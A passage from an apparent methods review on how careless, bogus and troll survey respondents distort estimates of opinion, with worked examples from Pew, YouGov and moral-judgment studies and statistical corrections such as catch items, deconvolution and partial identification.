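States United's *Americans' Views on Political Violence* (2023) found that inattentive and "expressive" respondents together caused surveys to overstate support for political violence by an average of 43 percent. The finding is based on a YouGov survey of 3,049 adults just before the 2022 midterm elections. One question identified inattentive respondents, and another identified expressive ones, who admitted that they answered surveys more from their feelings than from their true beliefs. More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States* cites this widely repeated finding but attributes the overstatement to carelessness alone, which it says can inflate estimates of support by more than 40 percent.

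Expressive respondents may read every word. Someone who says violence is acceptable out of anger at the other party has given a misleading answer, but not a careless one, so the 43 percent is not an estimate of the effect of carelessness. The figure is also a relative increase, which would raise 14 percent support to 20 percent and make a little under a third of the reported supporters spurious.

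### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov reported that 20 percent of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". It was an opt-in poll, in which the pollster recruits volunteers online and rewards them for answering. The following month, Pew Research Center asked five of the poll's questions, with the same wording and format, in a survey of 5,140 adults (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Pew recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen addresses, a method called probability sampling, so people cannot sign themselves up. In Pew's survey, 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed with the statement about the Holocaust, the same as in every other age group.

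The two surveys also differed on abortion, a subject on which dissent is not rare. In the opt-in poll, 48 percent of young adults said that abortion should always be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, such as to save the mother's life, compared with 23 percent in Pew's sample.

Pew had reason to suspect the young respondents in particular. In February 2022 it had asked people in another opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a class SSGN submarine, a type of nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those under 30 said yes, as did 24 percent of those who described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. The true share of Americans with this licence is close to zero. The survey had only 569 respondents, so the percentages for these groups are rough, but sampling error could not plausibly explain figures this high.

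In *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, a lecture on Pew's research, Courtney Kennedy considered whether these respondents might be genuine but unusual. If so, their answers should be plausible, and pollsters could correct for them by giving some people more weight. In a 2021 comparison, 27 percent of opt-in respondents aged 18 to 34 said they had served in the military, compared with 7 percent in Pew's probability samples and a benchmark of 4 percent. Kennedy concluded that many such respondents were not answering in good faith and that some may not have belonged to the groups they claimed. Weighting cannot correct for this, and may increase the error by giving extra influence to people who lied about their age.

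YouGov reached a similar conclusion about its own poll. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reports that the company's survey team had relaxed its standards to find enough people under 30. YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, said about half of that group should have been excluded.

His estimate allows a rough check on how far random ticking could explain the results. If half the group was bogus and the other half thought as Pew's young respondents did, 37 percent of the bogus half must have agreed with the Holocaust statement to raise overall agreement from 3 to 20 percent. That is close to the 40 percent expected if answers were spread evenly across a five-point scale with two ways to agree. For abortion, however, 73 percent of the bogus half must have been opposed, which evenly spread answers would produce only if nearly three-quarters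 of the options counted as opposition. Older people posing as young ones would not be enough to explain this figure either, since 39 percent of older Americans opposed legal abortion in a Pew survey from April 2023. Many of the bogus respondents must have favoured particular answers, or the genuine volunteers must have differed from Pew's panel.

### What a comparison of samples cannot isolate

Pew kept the wording the same, so wording cannot explain the difference between the polls. Almost everything else about the two samples differed, including how people joined and how thoroughly the pollster had screened them. The 17-point gap on the Holocaust question is therefore not an estimate of ε, the careless share, because it combines careless answers with deliberate lies, false ages and any real difference between people who volunteer for online polls and people who answer a letter.

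Lying may account for much of the false dissent on some subjects. Sunshine Hillygus, a political scientist at Duke University, told Undark that more than half of the people in her research who claimed to believe in conspiracy theories such as "Pizzagate", a false story about child trafficking at a Washington pizzeria, were trolls. Trolls have to read a question to find the outrageous answer, so checks for respondents who aren't reading may miss them.

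Probability samples can also be inaccurate, sometimes more so than opt-in samples. In the 2021 comparison, 33 percent of adults had a retirement savings account according to the benchmark, but Pew's probability samples put the figure at 51 percent and the opt-in samples at 46 percent. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, warned against dismissing opt-in polls in general and pointed out that they had predicted the 2020 presidential election more accurately than probability polls did. He advised particular caution when a finding depends, as the Holocaust result did, on sampling a small group accurately and on getting people to report their views correctly on a controversial topic.

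Even the remaining 3 percent is not a count of convinced Holocaust deniers. Pew said it would not have chosen this wording, because people with no opinion tend to agree with statements, "is a myth" is ambiguous, and the subject may provoke answers that express anger instead of belief. Random ticking probably explains little of the 3 percent. Undark cites an earlier Pew study in which bogus respondents made up 4 to 7 percent of opt-in samples but only 1 percent of probability samples. If 1 percent of respondents ticked evenly across a five-point scale, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the share who agree.

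Some disagreement remained after the change of sample. Young adults in Pew's survey were still less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist, as in other careful polls. A change of sample does not always remove high figures for political violence either. *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, a University of California, Davis, survey, found that 32.8 percent of Americans considered violence usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political objectives. Such attitudes changed little between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026), which describes a nationally representative survey of more than 8,000 adults.

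Counting anyone who approves at least once in 17 questions as a supporter makes a survey very sensitive to careless answers. A person who carelessly picked an approving answer one time in ten would have an 83 percent chance of being counted. But each careless person can add at most one supporter, so careless people would have to make up at least a sixth of the sample to account for most of the 32.8 percent. Vague wording and sincere approval in extreme circumstances are more likely to explain most of that figure.

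### Moral dilemmas and moral scales

In many studies of moral judgment, as in the experiments on violence, participants read a short story and decide whether somebody acted wrongly. In *Insufficient Effort Responding in Experimental Philosophy*, Pölzler reviewed how often people answer such studies without trying. Experimental philosophers mostly use surveys to find out how ordinary people apply concepts such as knowledge, free will and intention. From general survey research, Pölzler concluded that about 10 percent of participants make too little effort over considerable parts of a survey, the same share as in the worked question.

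He then gave figures from philosophy. In one of his own studies, which took about five minutes on average, participants said whether they agreed with moral sentences or whether the sentences were true. Eighteen percent failed a check that asked them to pick the field farthest to the left, 9 percent failed one that asked for any other field, and 12 percent could not recall an important part of a sentence they had just rated. Yet 48 percent finished too fast to have read everything carefully. Other philosophers gave him figures from their recent work. In one set of experiments, about 10 percent of participants failed at least one of two comprehension checks, and in another study 18 percent did.

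Pölzler still worried about careless answers in philosophy studies, even though these studies are short and about 70 percent of them succeeded when other researchers repeated them, compared with 36 percent in a well-known test of psychology. Short surveys reduce carelessness without eliminating it. Nearly all the repeated studies had originally reported an effect, and carelessness more often hides an effect than creates one, so the studies it had damaged most were probably missing from the test.

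His figures count the people who failed but do not show how they judged the moral questions. A researcher who excludes those people before the analysis cannot find out. The answers about whether the driver or the murderer was "justified" are especially useful because they are moral judgments of a described act, both from people who passed an attention test and from people who failed it. A language model that exactly matched the attentive participants in the car experiment would call the attack justified 12 percent of the time. Compared with everyone's answers, it would appear to miss 9 percentage points of human disagreement.

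Participants can also fail a check because the story is confusing. In an experiment in *Means to an end*, a study of how people judge attempted and accidental harm, the researchers excluded the 36 percent of participants who failed a check on what had happened in the story. Of those who remained, 26 percent failed a question about the character's intentions in the attempted-harm version of a story about coffee, while nobody failed it in the accidental version. Carelessness alone should not produce such a difference, and the researchers suspected that the attempted-harm version was confusing. They kept the participants who failed this question in the analysis.

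## Estimating how much of the spread is careless

A survey gives only the observed distribution, (1 − ε)p + εc, not ε, p or c separately. To estimate the careless share, ε, researchers can plant questions that only an inattentive person should get wrong, look at how few people chose the rarest answer, ask the same people twice, or fit a statistical model to each person's whole pattern of answers. Each method needs an assumption about how attentive or careless people answer, and the estimates can differ widely on the same data.

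### Catch items

A catch item is a question with a known or near-certain answer, which researchers include to identify people who are not reading. If attentive people never fail it, the failure rate equals ε, the share of people who are careless, multiplied by the chance that a careless person fails. Researchers observe the failure rate but have to guess that chance.

On Pew's submarine question, 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence that almost nobody has. If careless people choose between yes and no at random, half of them answer no and go undetected, so ε is 24 percent. If they always say yes, ε is 12 percent. If they mostly say no, ε could be far higher than 24 percent.

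There is some evidence that some respondents say yes out of habit. Another Pew Research Center study asked 16 yes/no questions on topics from smoking to workers' compensation, and young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were significantly more likely than others to answer yes to ten or more. But someone who tossed a coin for each answer would get ten or more yeses 23 percent of the time, so random answers could explain part of the difference.

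The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), a widely used test of moral values, has 32 questions, two of which are not scored. One asks how relevant it is to judgments of right and wrong "whether or not someone was good at math". The other asks for agreement with "It is better to do good than to do bad". The next statement, which is scored, condemns hurting a defenceless animal, much as the worked question does. It is useful to have a catch item so close to that statement because ε can differ from one question to the next.

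In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, participants failed the maths item if they rated it at least "somewhat relevant", and failed the other item if they disagreed with it. Three of the six options on each item were wrong, so a random respondent would fail both items a quarter of the time. The researchers excluded only the 11 of 312 participants who failed both. Multiplying that share by four gives an ε of 14 percent.

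This rule cannot catch straight-liners, who give every item the same answer. Both scales run from 0 to 5, so a straight-liner who picks 3, 4 or 5 fails the maths item and passes the other, while one who picks 0, 1 or 2 passes the maths item and fails the other.

Attentive people may also fail a catch item. Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, gave the questionnaire to 1,076 British participants. Of these, 159 failed the maths item, 18 failed the other item, and eight failed both. If the cut-offs were the same as in the harm study, doubling the failure rates gives an ε of 30 percent from the maths item and 3 percent from the other.

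Of the 18 people who failed the second item, eight also failed the maths item. About half should have done so if all 18 were answering at random. That fits a sample with about 36 random respondents, who would account for only about 18 of the failures on the maths item. The other 140 people who failed it may have been careless in a different way, by agreeing with everything, or they may have meant their answers. Two flagged participants disputed the item, and Mobayed and Sanders accepted that maths could matter to a consequentialist, who judges actions by weighing up their results. Mobayed and Sanders then removed only those people who had both failed the maths item and finished the questionnaire in under four minutes.

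If a share ε of participants are careless and fail a check with probability h, and attentive participants fail it with probability e, the overall failure rate is εh + (1 − ε)e. If ε is 10 percent, h is 50 percent and e is 5 percent, then 9.5 percent of participants fail. A researcher who ignored the attentive failures would double that figure, because h is one half, and estimate that 19 percent of participants are careless. Checks against outside records can also count valid respondents as bad ones. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports that matching respondents to voter files increased error because it removed valid cases.

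Failure rates also differ between samples. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, only 77 of 2,212 visitors to a research website, or 3.5 percent, gave the questionnaire's catch item a high rating, and excluding them did not significantly change the results. A researcher therefore cannot safely reuse the value of ε from another survey.

### The rarest answer as an upper limit

Many published datasets contain no catch items, but the answers can still give an upper bound on ε, the careless share. If careless answers fall evenly across the K options, every option receives at least ε/K of all answers, so ε cannot exceed K times the smallest observed share. In the worked question, when a tenth of the answers are careless, the smallest observed share is 2.9 percent, so the upper bound is 14.5 percent.

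The limit is 4.5 points too high because 1 percent of attentive people also chose the rarest answer. On the polarised question, no attentive person chose the middle option, so the 2 percent of answers it received were all careless, and the limit is exactly 10 percent. The most informative question is therefore one with an option that no attentive person would pick, even if people disagree strongly about the others. If attentive people's answers are spread evenly across the scale, the limit is useless because it is 100 percent.

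With only 200 respondents, about six would choose "strongly disagree" in the worked question. By chance the number could be as low as two or as high as ten, so the limit could be anything from 5 to 25 percent. The smallest of several shares is also likely to be low partly by chance. A researcher who has many questions and believes that ε is similar on all of them can take the lowest limit, but should first allow for these errors.

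The assumption that careless answers are spread evenly across the options matters more. If the careless tenth all ticked the midpoint of the worked question, the rarest answer would have a share of 0.9 percent, and the method would put ε below 4.5 percent when it is actually 10 percent. If researchers know how the careless answers are distributed, the upper limit on ε is the smallest ratio of an option's observed share to its share of the careless answers, but they rarely know this. The method also gives no lower limit, since every "strongly disagree" could be sincere.

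### Asking the same people twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that, for questions with two options, one answer per person cannot separate lasting disagreement from noise, however many people take part. Suppose a question divides people 50–50. Everyone may be tossing a coin, half may firmly prefer each option, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to choose. In all three cases, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time.

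Asking the same person again identifies the firm camps, because their members never contradict themselves, while coin-tossers and people with no preference do so half the time. Saravanan and colleagues showed that the gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves measures the lasting differences between people. Telling coin-tossers from people with no preference requires an option to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on simulated data.

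Repeat consistency is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Turning it into an estimate of ε requires two further assumptions, that attentive people's opinions are stable and that careless answers fall evenly. Two attentive answers then always match, and any other pair matches one time in K. With K = 5 and ε = 0.10, the result depends on who is careless the second time:

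- If lapses strike independently, 81 percent of pairs are attentive on both occasions, and a fifth of the remaining 19 percent match by chance. People repeat their answer 85 percent of the time.
- If the same people are careless both times, 90 percent of pairs are attentive, and a fifth of the remaining 10 percent match by chance. People repeat their answer 92 percent of the time.

A researcher who finds that 85 percent of repeated answers match cannot tell whether the rate of careless answers, ε, is 10 percent, with independent lapses, or 19 percent, with the same people careless each time. Repeating questions also fails to detect respondents who always choose the same column, because their answers match every time.

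Moral opinions are often less stable than the method assumes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants, who had passed an attention check, repeated only 51 percent of their ratings on a seven-point scale in the second round. By the same arithmetic, 35 percent of the ratings were careless if lapses were independent and 57 percent if they were not, which is hard to believe. The sizes of the changes also suggest that participants were wavering rather than answering at random. Two differing ratings chosen at random would be 2.7 points apart on average, but the changed ratings moved by 1.9 points. The correlation between the two rounds was similar to that for other moral questionnaires, so ratings of these dilemmas were not unusually unstable.

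*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found similar instability among paid annotators. Sixteen people completed four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and repeated them two weeks later. Each task had 50 texts, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Participants gave a text the same label both times in 74 percent of cases. Individual rates ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, so a few careless people cannot have caused most of the inconsistency.

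The result that Saravanan and colleagues proved applies to the task on offensive messages because that task had two options. Two different annotators disagreed 31.7 percent of the time, and annotators disagreed with themselves 25.6 percent of the time. The 6-point gap is about a fifth of the disagreement between annotators, so lasting differences between people explain only a small part of the spread on these hard texts, though a sample of 16 makes the estimate rough.

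Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two rates together would reveal the cause of disagreement. Consistent annotators who disagreed with one another would indicate a subjective text, while inconsistent annotators would indicate ambiguity or poor work. To test this, two researchers classified each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers often disagreed, and their final classifications did not predict either rate.

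Even an expert who is trying hard can be inconsistent. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes a reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, using a scheme the reader had devised. When the reader repeated the task weeks or months later, the segments began in much the same places but many labels changed, often because a role now started one step earlier or later. This is one person doing an unusual task, but random answers would not produce such an orderly shift. Inconsistent answers to a repeated question are therefore weak evidence of carelessness, unless the question is so easy that an attentive person would hardly ever change the answer.

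### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses repeated answers to separate stable opinion from noise in the labels used to test classifiers. It defines a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the chance that any one label differs from the person's primary label.

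On a two-option question, people contradict themselves when exactly one of their two labels has flipped. The rate of self-contradiction, r, is therefore 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

In one group of comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so the flip rate was about 17.6 percent. The next step removes the flips from each option's share:

corrected share = (observed share − f/(K − 1)) / (1 − Kf/(K − 1))

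If six in ten annotators called one of those comments toxic, the corrected share is about 65 percent. Any share that would fall below zero becomes zero. The correction is the mixture formula solved for p, with evenly spread noise and ε equal to Kf/(K − 1). On a two-option question, ε is twice the flip rate because half of all random answers match the primary label.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had judged toxic or not. The data included about 100,000 repeated labels but very few for any single comment, so they pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. The average flip rate was 12.2 percent, equivalent to an ε of 24 percent. That figure includes changes of mind as well as carelessness, and it leaves out carelessness by annotators who gave every comment the same label.

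The correction lowered a toxicity classifier's ROC AUC from .95 to .73. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The usual test compares the classifier with the majority label, while the new one compares it with each annotator's estimated primary label. The score fell because of this change in the standard, while removing noise raised it. A classifier that always gave the majority label would score a perfect 1 on the usual test, .70 against the raw individual labels, and .73 against the individual labels with the noise removed.

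The researchers checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, treating each annotator's most frequent label as the primary one. The correction closed about a third of the gap in ROC AUC between single labels and these primary labels, and about a quarter of the gap in accuracy. The estimated flip rate was 11.2 percent, close to the actual rate of 10.1 percent.

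In many datasets, no annotator labels the same item twice. For these, Gordon and colleagues predicted each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and counted the prediction errors as flips. This estimate can be far off. On a collection of web pages rated for adult content, it gave a flip rate of 22.6 percent, while the repeated labels gave 5.4 percent.

The method also assumes that a flipped label is equally likely to be any of the other options. A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Gordon and colleagues noted that a fact-checker who changes a verdict on an article probably focused on a different part of it the second time.

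Later work has looked for patterns in the remaining disagreement. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates each annotator's competence while allowing for consistent differences between groups of annotators. Chew and colleagues found that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed in their interpretations, which random slips would not produce.

### Inferring carelessness from the whole answer pattern

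Catch items, the rarest-answer limit and repeated questions can all fail when careless people choose the same column for every question. The table shows the estimate each method would produce for the worked question if the true ε were 10 percent, opinions were stable and the same people were careless on both occasions. The catch item is "It is better to do good than to do bad".

| How the careless tenth answer | Catch item, failures doubled | Limit from the rarest answer | Repeat consistency |
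|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Always "strongly agree" | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Always "strongly disagree" | 20% | 4.5% | 0% |

Straight-liners are easier to recognise across several questions, especially if some are reverse-worded, because they agree with both a statement and its opposite. A mixture model uses this pattern to estimate the share of careless respondents. It describes how attentive and careless respondents would each answer, then finds the mix of the two that best fits everyone's answers.

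In *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, Zhang, Domingue and colleagues (2025) developed such a model for sliders, on which people mark a point on a line between two extremes. In the model, an attentive answer depends on the person's level of the trait, how easy the statement is to agree with, and the direction of the wording. Careless answers all come from one beta distribution, a curve that can be flat, humped or high at both ends. The curve is the same for every statement because a person who hasn't read a statement can't respond to its content. The model estimates the curve along with ε, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that careless answers are spread evenly along the line.

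The researchers applied the model to a survey in which people used sliders to respond to 18 statements about their height and sense of autonomy, nine of them reverse-worded. The estimated share of careless answers was 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6.9 to 9.2. These answers clustered at both ends of the slider, but more towards the left, and their average position was about a third of the way along. The same people then answered the same statements on a five-point scale. A similar model put the careless share at 4.7 percent. A little over half of those careless answers fell on the two lowest options, compared with the 40 percent expected if they were spread evenly across all five. The sliders always came first, so the change in format may not be the reason for the lower share.

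The models for the two formats flagged mostly different people as careless. They agreed on 90.7 percent of respondents, but nearly all of these were people neither model flagged. The published figures imply that both models flagged only about 1.7 percent of the sample. The overlap would be about 0.4 percent if carelessness on the two formats were unrelated, and 4.7 percent if one careless group contained the other. The truth may therefore lie between the two assumptions behind the repeat-consistency figures of 85 and 92 percent, although classification errors would also reduce the overlap.

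Mixture models depend on a correct description of attentive people. Zhang and colleagues designed the careless class to absorb any answer pattern that departs systematically from that description, so it could include someone with an unusual but sincere combination of moral views. The model also treats each person as careless throughout or not at all. In simulations with 300 respondents, it overestimated ε when careless people kept to one end of the slider, giving 7.5 percent when the true share was 5 and 18.6 when it was 15. The researchers considered this bias small, but it matters for a consensus item. If the true share is 5 percent, an error of 2.5 points in ε changes the expected number of careless dissenters by half.

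### Carelessness or a confusing question

Confusion can also spread answers across a scale, so a researcher who attributes all of the spread to carelessness will overestimate ε. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how confusing each moral scenario was, as well as how moral the action was. Their study followed up an earlier test of language models that included reworded scenarios such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten".

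People found these reworded scenarios much more confusing than the originals, with average confusion ratings of 2.70 and 1.45. Their moral ratings also varied more, with the average standard deviation on a nine-point scale rising from 1.30 to 1.66. Random answering could produce the same increase. About a fifth of the original answers would have to become random if they centred on the neutral point, and fewer if opinion was one-sided. The moral ratings alone are not enough to distinguish random answering from unclear wording, but the confusion ratings make unclear wording the more likely explanation.

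Across 204 scenarios, confusion ratings had a correlation of .38 with the standard deviation of the moral ratings. Confusion accounted for about 14 percent of the variance in spread between scenarios, and the rest could come from honest disagreement, carelessness or chance. Careless respondents also rate confusion carelessly, and if they do so at random, they make clear scenarios look somewhat confusing.

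Unclear wording affects answers to one question, even from people who read it carefully, while careless people also answer clear questions poorly. Researchers can therefore take the people who passed the catch items and compare the spread of their answers to a confusing question with the spread on clear questions nearby. If the spread is wide only on the confusing question, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. Dillion and colleagues also found that a language model could help spot such questions before a survey begins, since GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at .81 with people's actual ratings.

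## Removing careless answers without removing minority views

Researchers who suspect careless answers can drop the respondents who gave them, give those respondents less weight, subtract the expected noise from the totals, or fit a model that separates noise from opinion. Any of these methods can also remove genuine minority views.

### Dropping people and weighting them down

Dropping people who fail a check still leaves the careless people who pass it by luck. Suppose a tenth of the people who answer the worked question tick at random, and every attentive person passes the catch item. If the item has two options, one of them right, half the careless people also pass and make up 5.3 percent of the remaining sample. The share who reject the statement falls from 5.8 to 4.0 percent, still double the 2 percent among attentive people. If the item has five options, one of them right, only a fifth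 of the careless people pass, and the share falls to 2.8 percent.

Excluding more people does not always leave a cleaner sample. Pew Research Center compared three screening methods on 11,114 Americans who took an opt-in survey just after the 2024 presidential election. Four trap questions, such as whether people had ever visited the International Space Station, flagged 18 percent of the sample. A commercial service that tests people before a survey and checks their devices flagged 48 percent. The third method, which kept only people whose details matched a national voter file, excluded 64 percent.

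To see how much carelessness remained, Pew checked whether the order of the options affected the answers. Order should make little difference to attentive people, but careless people online tend to pick options near the top. Before screening, 43 percent opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay legally when that option came first, and 34 percent when it came second. The trap questions cut this 9-point gap to 4 points and the commercial service cut it to 5, but voter matching widened it to 14. About half the sample had declined to give a name and address, but most of these people seemed genuine, and their answers showed a gap of only 2 points.

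Removing careless respondents can also expose another error. In Pew's analysis, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48 percent each before screening, which was right for Harris but 2 points too low for Trump. Harris led by 3 points after screening with the trap questions, 6 with the commercial service and 7 with voter matching. Pew concluded that genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and that bogus respondents, who often seem to claim they voted for the winner, had offset this. So if a result becomes less accurate after an exclusion, that doesn't prove the exclusion removed the wrong people.

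Researchers can weight each answer by the probability that it is attentive, instead of deciding whether to keep or remove each person. To do this, they need to know the careless share ε and how careless answers are distributed. In the worked question, attentive people supply 0.9 of the 2.9 points at "strongly disagree", so each of these answers gets a weight of 0.31, and together they count for the correct 0.9 points.

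Using the same probabilities as a cut-off would erase the minority views. Careless answers outnumber attentive ones on both "disagree" options and, by 2 points to 1.8, on the middle option. A researcher who deleted every answer that was more likely careless than attentive would therefore remove all three options and report that everybody agrees. Without other evidence about the person, such a rule always works against the rarest opinions.

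### Subtracting the expected noise

Subtraction keeps everyone in the sample and corrects the totals. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

p = (observed − εc) / (1 − ε)

In the worked question, careless respondents account for 4 of the 5.8 percentage points at the far end of the scale. Subtracting them leaves 1.8 points. Dividing that by 0.9, the attentive fraction of the sample, gives 2 percent, which is the share of attentive respondents who chose that answer.

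A researcher who believed that ε was 15 percent would subtract 6 points from 5.8 and get −0.2 percent. This impossible result means that ε is too high, that the careless answers are not evenly spread, or that the sample is too small for the correction. Setting negative shares to zero, as Gordon and colleagues do, gives a usable number but implies that no attentive person disagrees. A smaller error in ε produces no warning. At 14 percent, the corrected share is 0.2 percent, and the correction has removed almost nine-tenths of the genuine dissenters.

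The table compares these treatments of the worked question when the true ε is 10 percent.

| Treatment | Share at the far end (options 4 and 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Drop people who fail a two-option check | 4.0% |
| Drop people who fail a five-option check | 2.8% |
| Delete every answer more likely careless than attentive | 0% |
| Subtract noise, assuming ε = 5% | 4.0% |
| Subtract noise, assuming ε = 10% | 2.0% |
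| Subtract noise, assuming ε = 15% | −0.2% |

Even with the right ε, subtraction needs a large sample. With 200 respondents, chance alone could put the corrected share between about −1.6 and 5.6 percent. Subtraction also depends on correctly assuming how careless answers are distributed. If the careless tenth had all ticked the midpoint, only 1.8 percent of answers would be at the far end, and subtracting evenly spread noise would give −2.4 percent.

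Subtraction has the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide which individuals were careless. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) applies this correction to the crosswise model, the technique for sensitive questions described earlier. Published estimates of inattention in such surveys range from 12 to 30 percent, and the inattentive respondents are often hard to identify.

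### Careless people have opinions too

A perfect correction would recover p, the distribution of attentive answers, which may differ from the views of the whole population. People who did not read the statement about hurting animals still have views on cruelty. If their views differ from those of attentive people, removing their answers changes whom the survey represents.

Careless respondents do seem to differ from careful ones in other ways. Quartz's *Careless people are skewing the results of scientific studies* describes research by the psychologist Nathan Bowling, in which careless students had lower grades and missed more classes. Acquaintances also rated them as less pleasant, less conscientious and less emotionally stable. Bowling warned that discarding their answers also skews results, because a survey of only the most organised people does not represent the general population.

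Differences in age, education and background are less consistent. In the car-attack experiment by Westwood and colleagues, older, white and more educated participants were more likely to pass the engagement test. White participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to pass after controlling for the other traits. In the second experiment, race and education made no clear difference. The researchers reported that removing disengaged participants did not meaningfully change the sample's make-up.

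Respondents to opt-in surveys may give false personal details. Pew's trap questions flagged self-described Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and men 9 points more often than women. Pew warned against concluding that Hispanic people answer surveys badly, since bogus respondents probably claim to belong to groups that researchers are looking for, or say yes to the ethnicity question out of habit. A few data errors can also create a false pattern. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026) re-examined a study of people who tend to agree with any statement. Fourteen of the 2,055 respondents in one wave had an education code of −3105, which meant "none of the above". Correcting these codes reversed the estimated link between education and the tendency to agree.

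After each exclusion, Pew reweighted the remaining respondents to match the population on age, gender, education, race and region. This restores the balance between groups, but it assumes that the people removed from each group think like those who remain. This assumption can't be tested with the survey data, because the people removed did not give their real opinions.

### Putting limits on the missing opinions

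In *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) explain that excluding everyone who fails a check can bias results in two separate ways. The check misclassifies some respondents, and exclusion changes the composition of the sample. They deal with both by calculating a range of possible values for the population, a method called partial identification.

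Westwood and colleagues set out a version of the calculation in the appendix to their 2021 draft. They imagine that each person has two possible answers, one for when they are engaged and one for when they are not. The survey records only one of them, but the researcher wants to know the average engaged answer across the whole population. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the engaged share, π. If engaged people always pass the check and disengaged people pass with a known probability β, then π = (pass rate − β) / (1 − β). For a question with K options, β might be 1/K.
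2. Estimate the engaged people's average answer, μ, by subtraction. The people who failed the check show how disengaged people answer, so the researcher does not have to assume that noise is evenly spread.
3. Add the missing opinions. If the disengaged people's true average is λ, the population average is πμ + (1 − π)λ. The researcher then tries every plausible value of λ.

In the experiment about the Iowa murder, for example, 19 percent of participants could not name the state. If the question had offered five options and disengaged participants had guessed at random, a fifth of them would have passed by chance, so the disengaged group would make up about 24 percent of the sample. Overall, 10 percent of those who read about a political murder called it justified, with 34 percent doing so among those who failed the question and 4 percent among those who passed. Some of those who passed were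 guessing, and if they answered the way those who failed did, only about 2.5 percent of engaged participants called the murder justified.

In the worked question, μ is 2 percent and π is 90 percent, so the share of the population that rejects the statement is 1.8 percent plus a tenth of λ, the share of careless people who would reject it after reading it. If λ could take any value, the range runs from 1.8 to 11.8 percent. If λ is at most a fifth, the upper limit falls to 3.8 percent. The uncorrected figure of 5.8 percent is possible under the first assumption but too high under the second, and the survey didn't record the views needed to choose between them.

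Some conclusions, however, hold across even the widest range. In the draft by Westwood and colleagues, at least 76 percent of participants would want the Iowa murderer charged when he belonged to their own party, whatever the disengaged participants really thought. A researcher could show in the same way that a moral consensus does not depend on disengaged participants.

The lower end of these ranges can also mislead. In the talk summary *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, Grimmer (2023) reported that survey data on extreme anti-democratic attitudes were consistent with effectively no support. Zero is therefore within the range, but the data do not rule out a small group of sincere supporters. Leaving them out of a human reference distribution would require better evidence.

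The calculation also assumes that disengaged people who pass the check answer the other questions the same way as those who fail. Tyler (2025), in *Bounding causal effects in survey experiments with noncompliance or inattention*, explains how this assumption can fail. If disengaged people always pick the first option, and the options appear in a fixed order, their result on the check will be related to the opinions they report. A habit of agreeing can have the same effect. When researchers are unsure of the probability of passing by chance, Tyler recommends trying several values.

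His method still assumes that attentive people never fail, which Kalmoe and Mason disputed for the question about the state. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, use three checks to allow for both attentive people who fail and inattentive people who pass. The seven unknowns are the share of people who are attentive and the pass rates of attentive and inattentive people on each check. Three checks give eight possible combinations of passes and failures, whose shares add up to 100 percent, so seven of the shares are independent. These seven shares are enough to find the unknowns if, among people with the same level of attention and the same background, passing one check is unrelated to passing another.

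Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. Only 66 percent got all three right, but Nakamura and Imai estimated that a larger share had taken in the tips. A rule that required three correct answers would therefore have excluded some people who had read and understood them. But three checks do not help if the same habit affects them all. For example, someone who says yes to everything would fail all of Pew's trap questions.

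### Judging annotators by the majority

Annotation projects rarely have catch items for every worker, so many estimate reliability from the labels themselves. The best-known method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that each item has one true label. It starts with a provisional label for each item, usually the most popular one, and estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often they match it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats these steps until the results stabilize.

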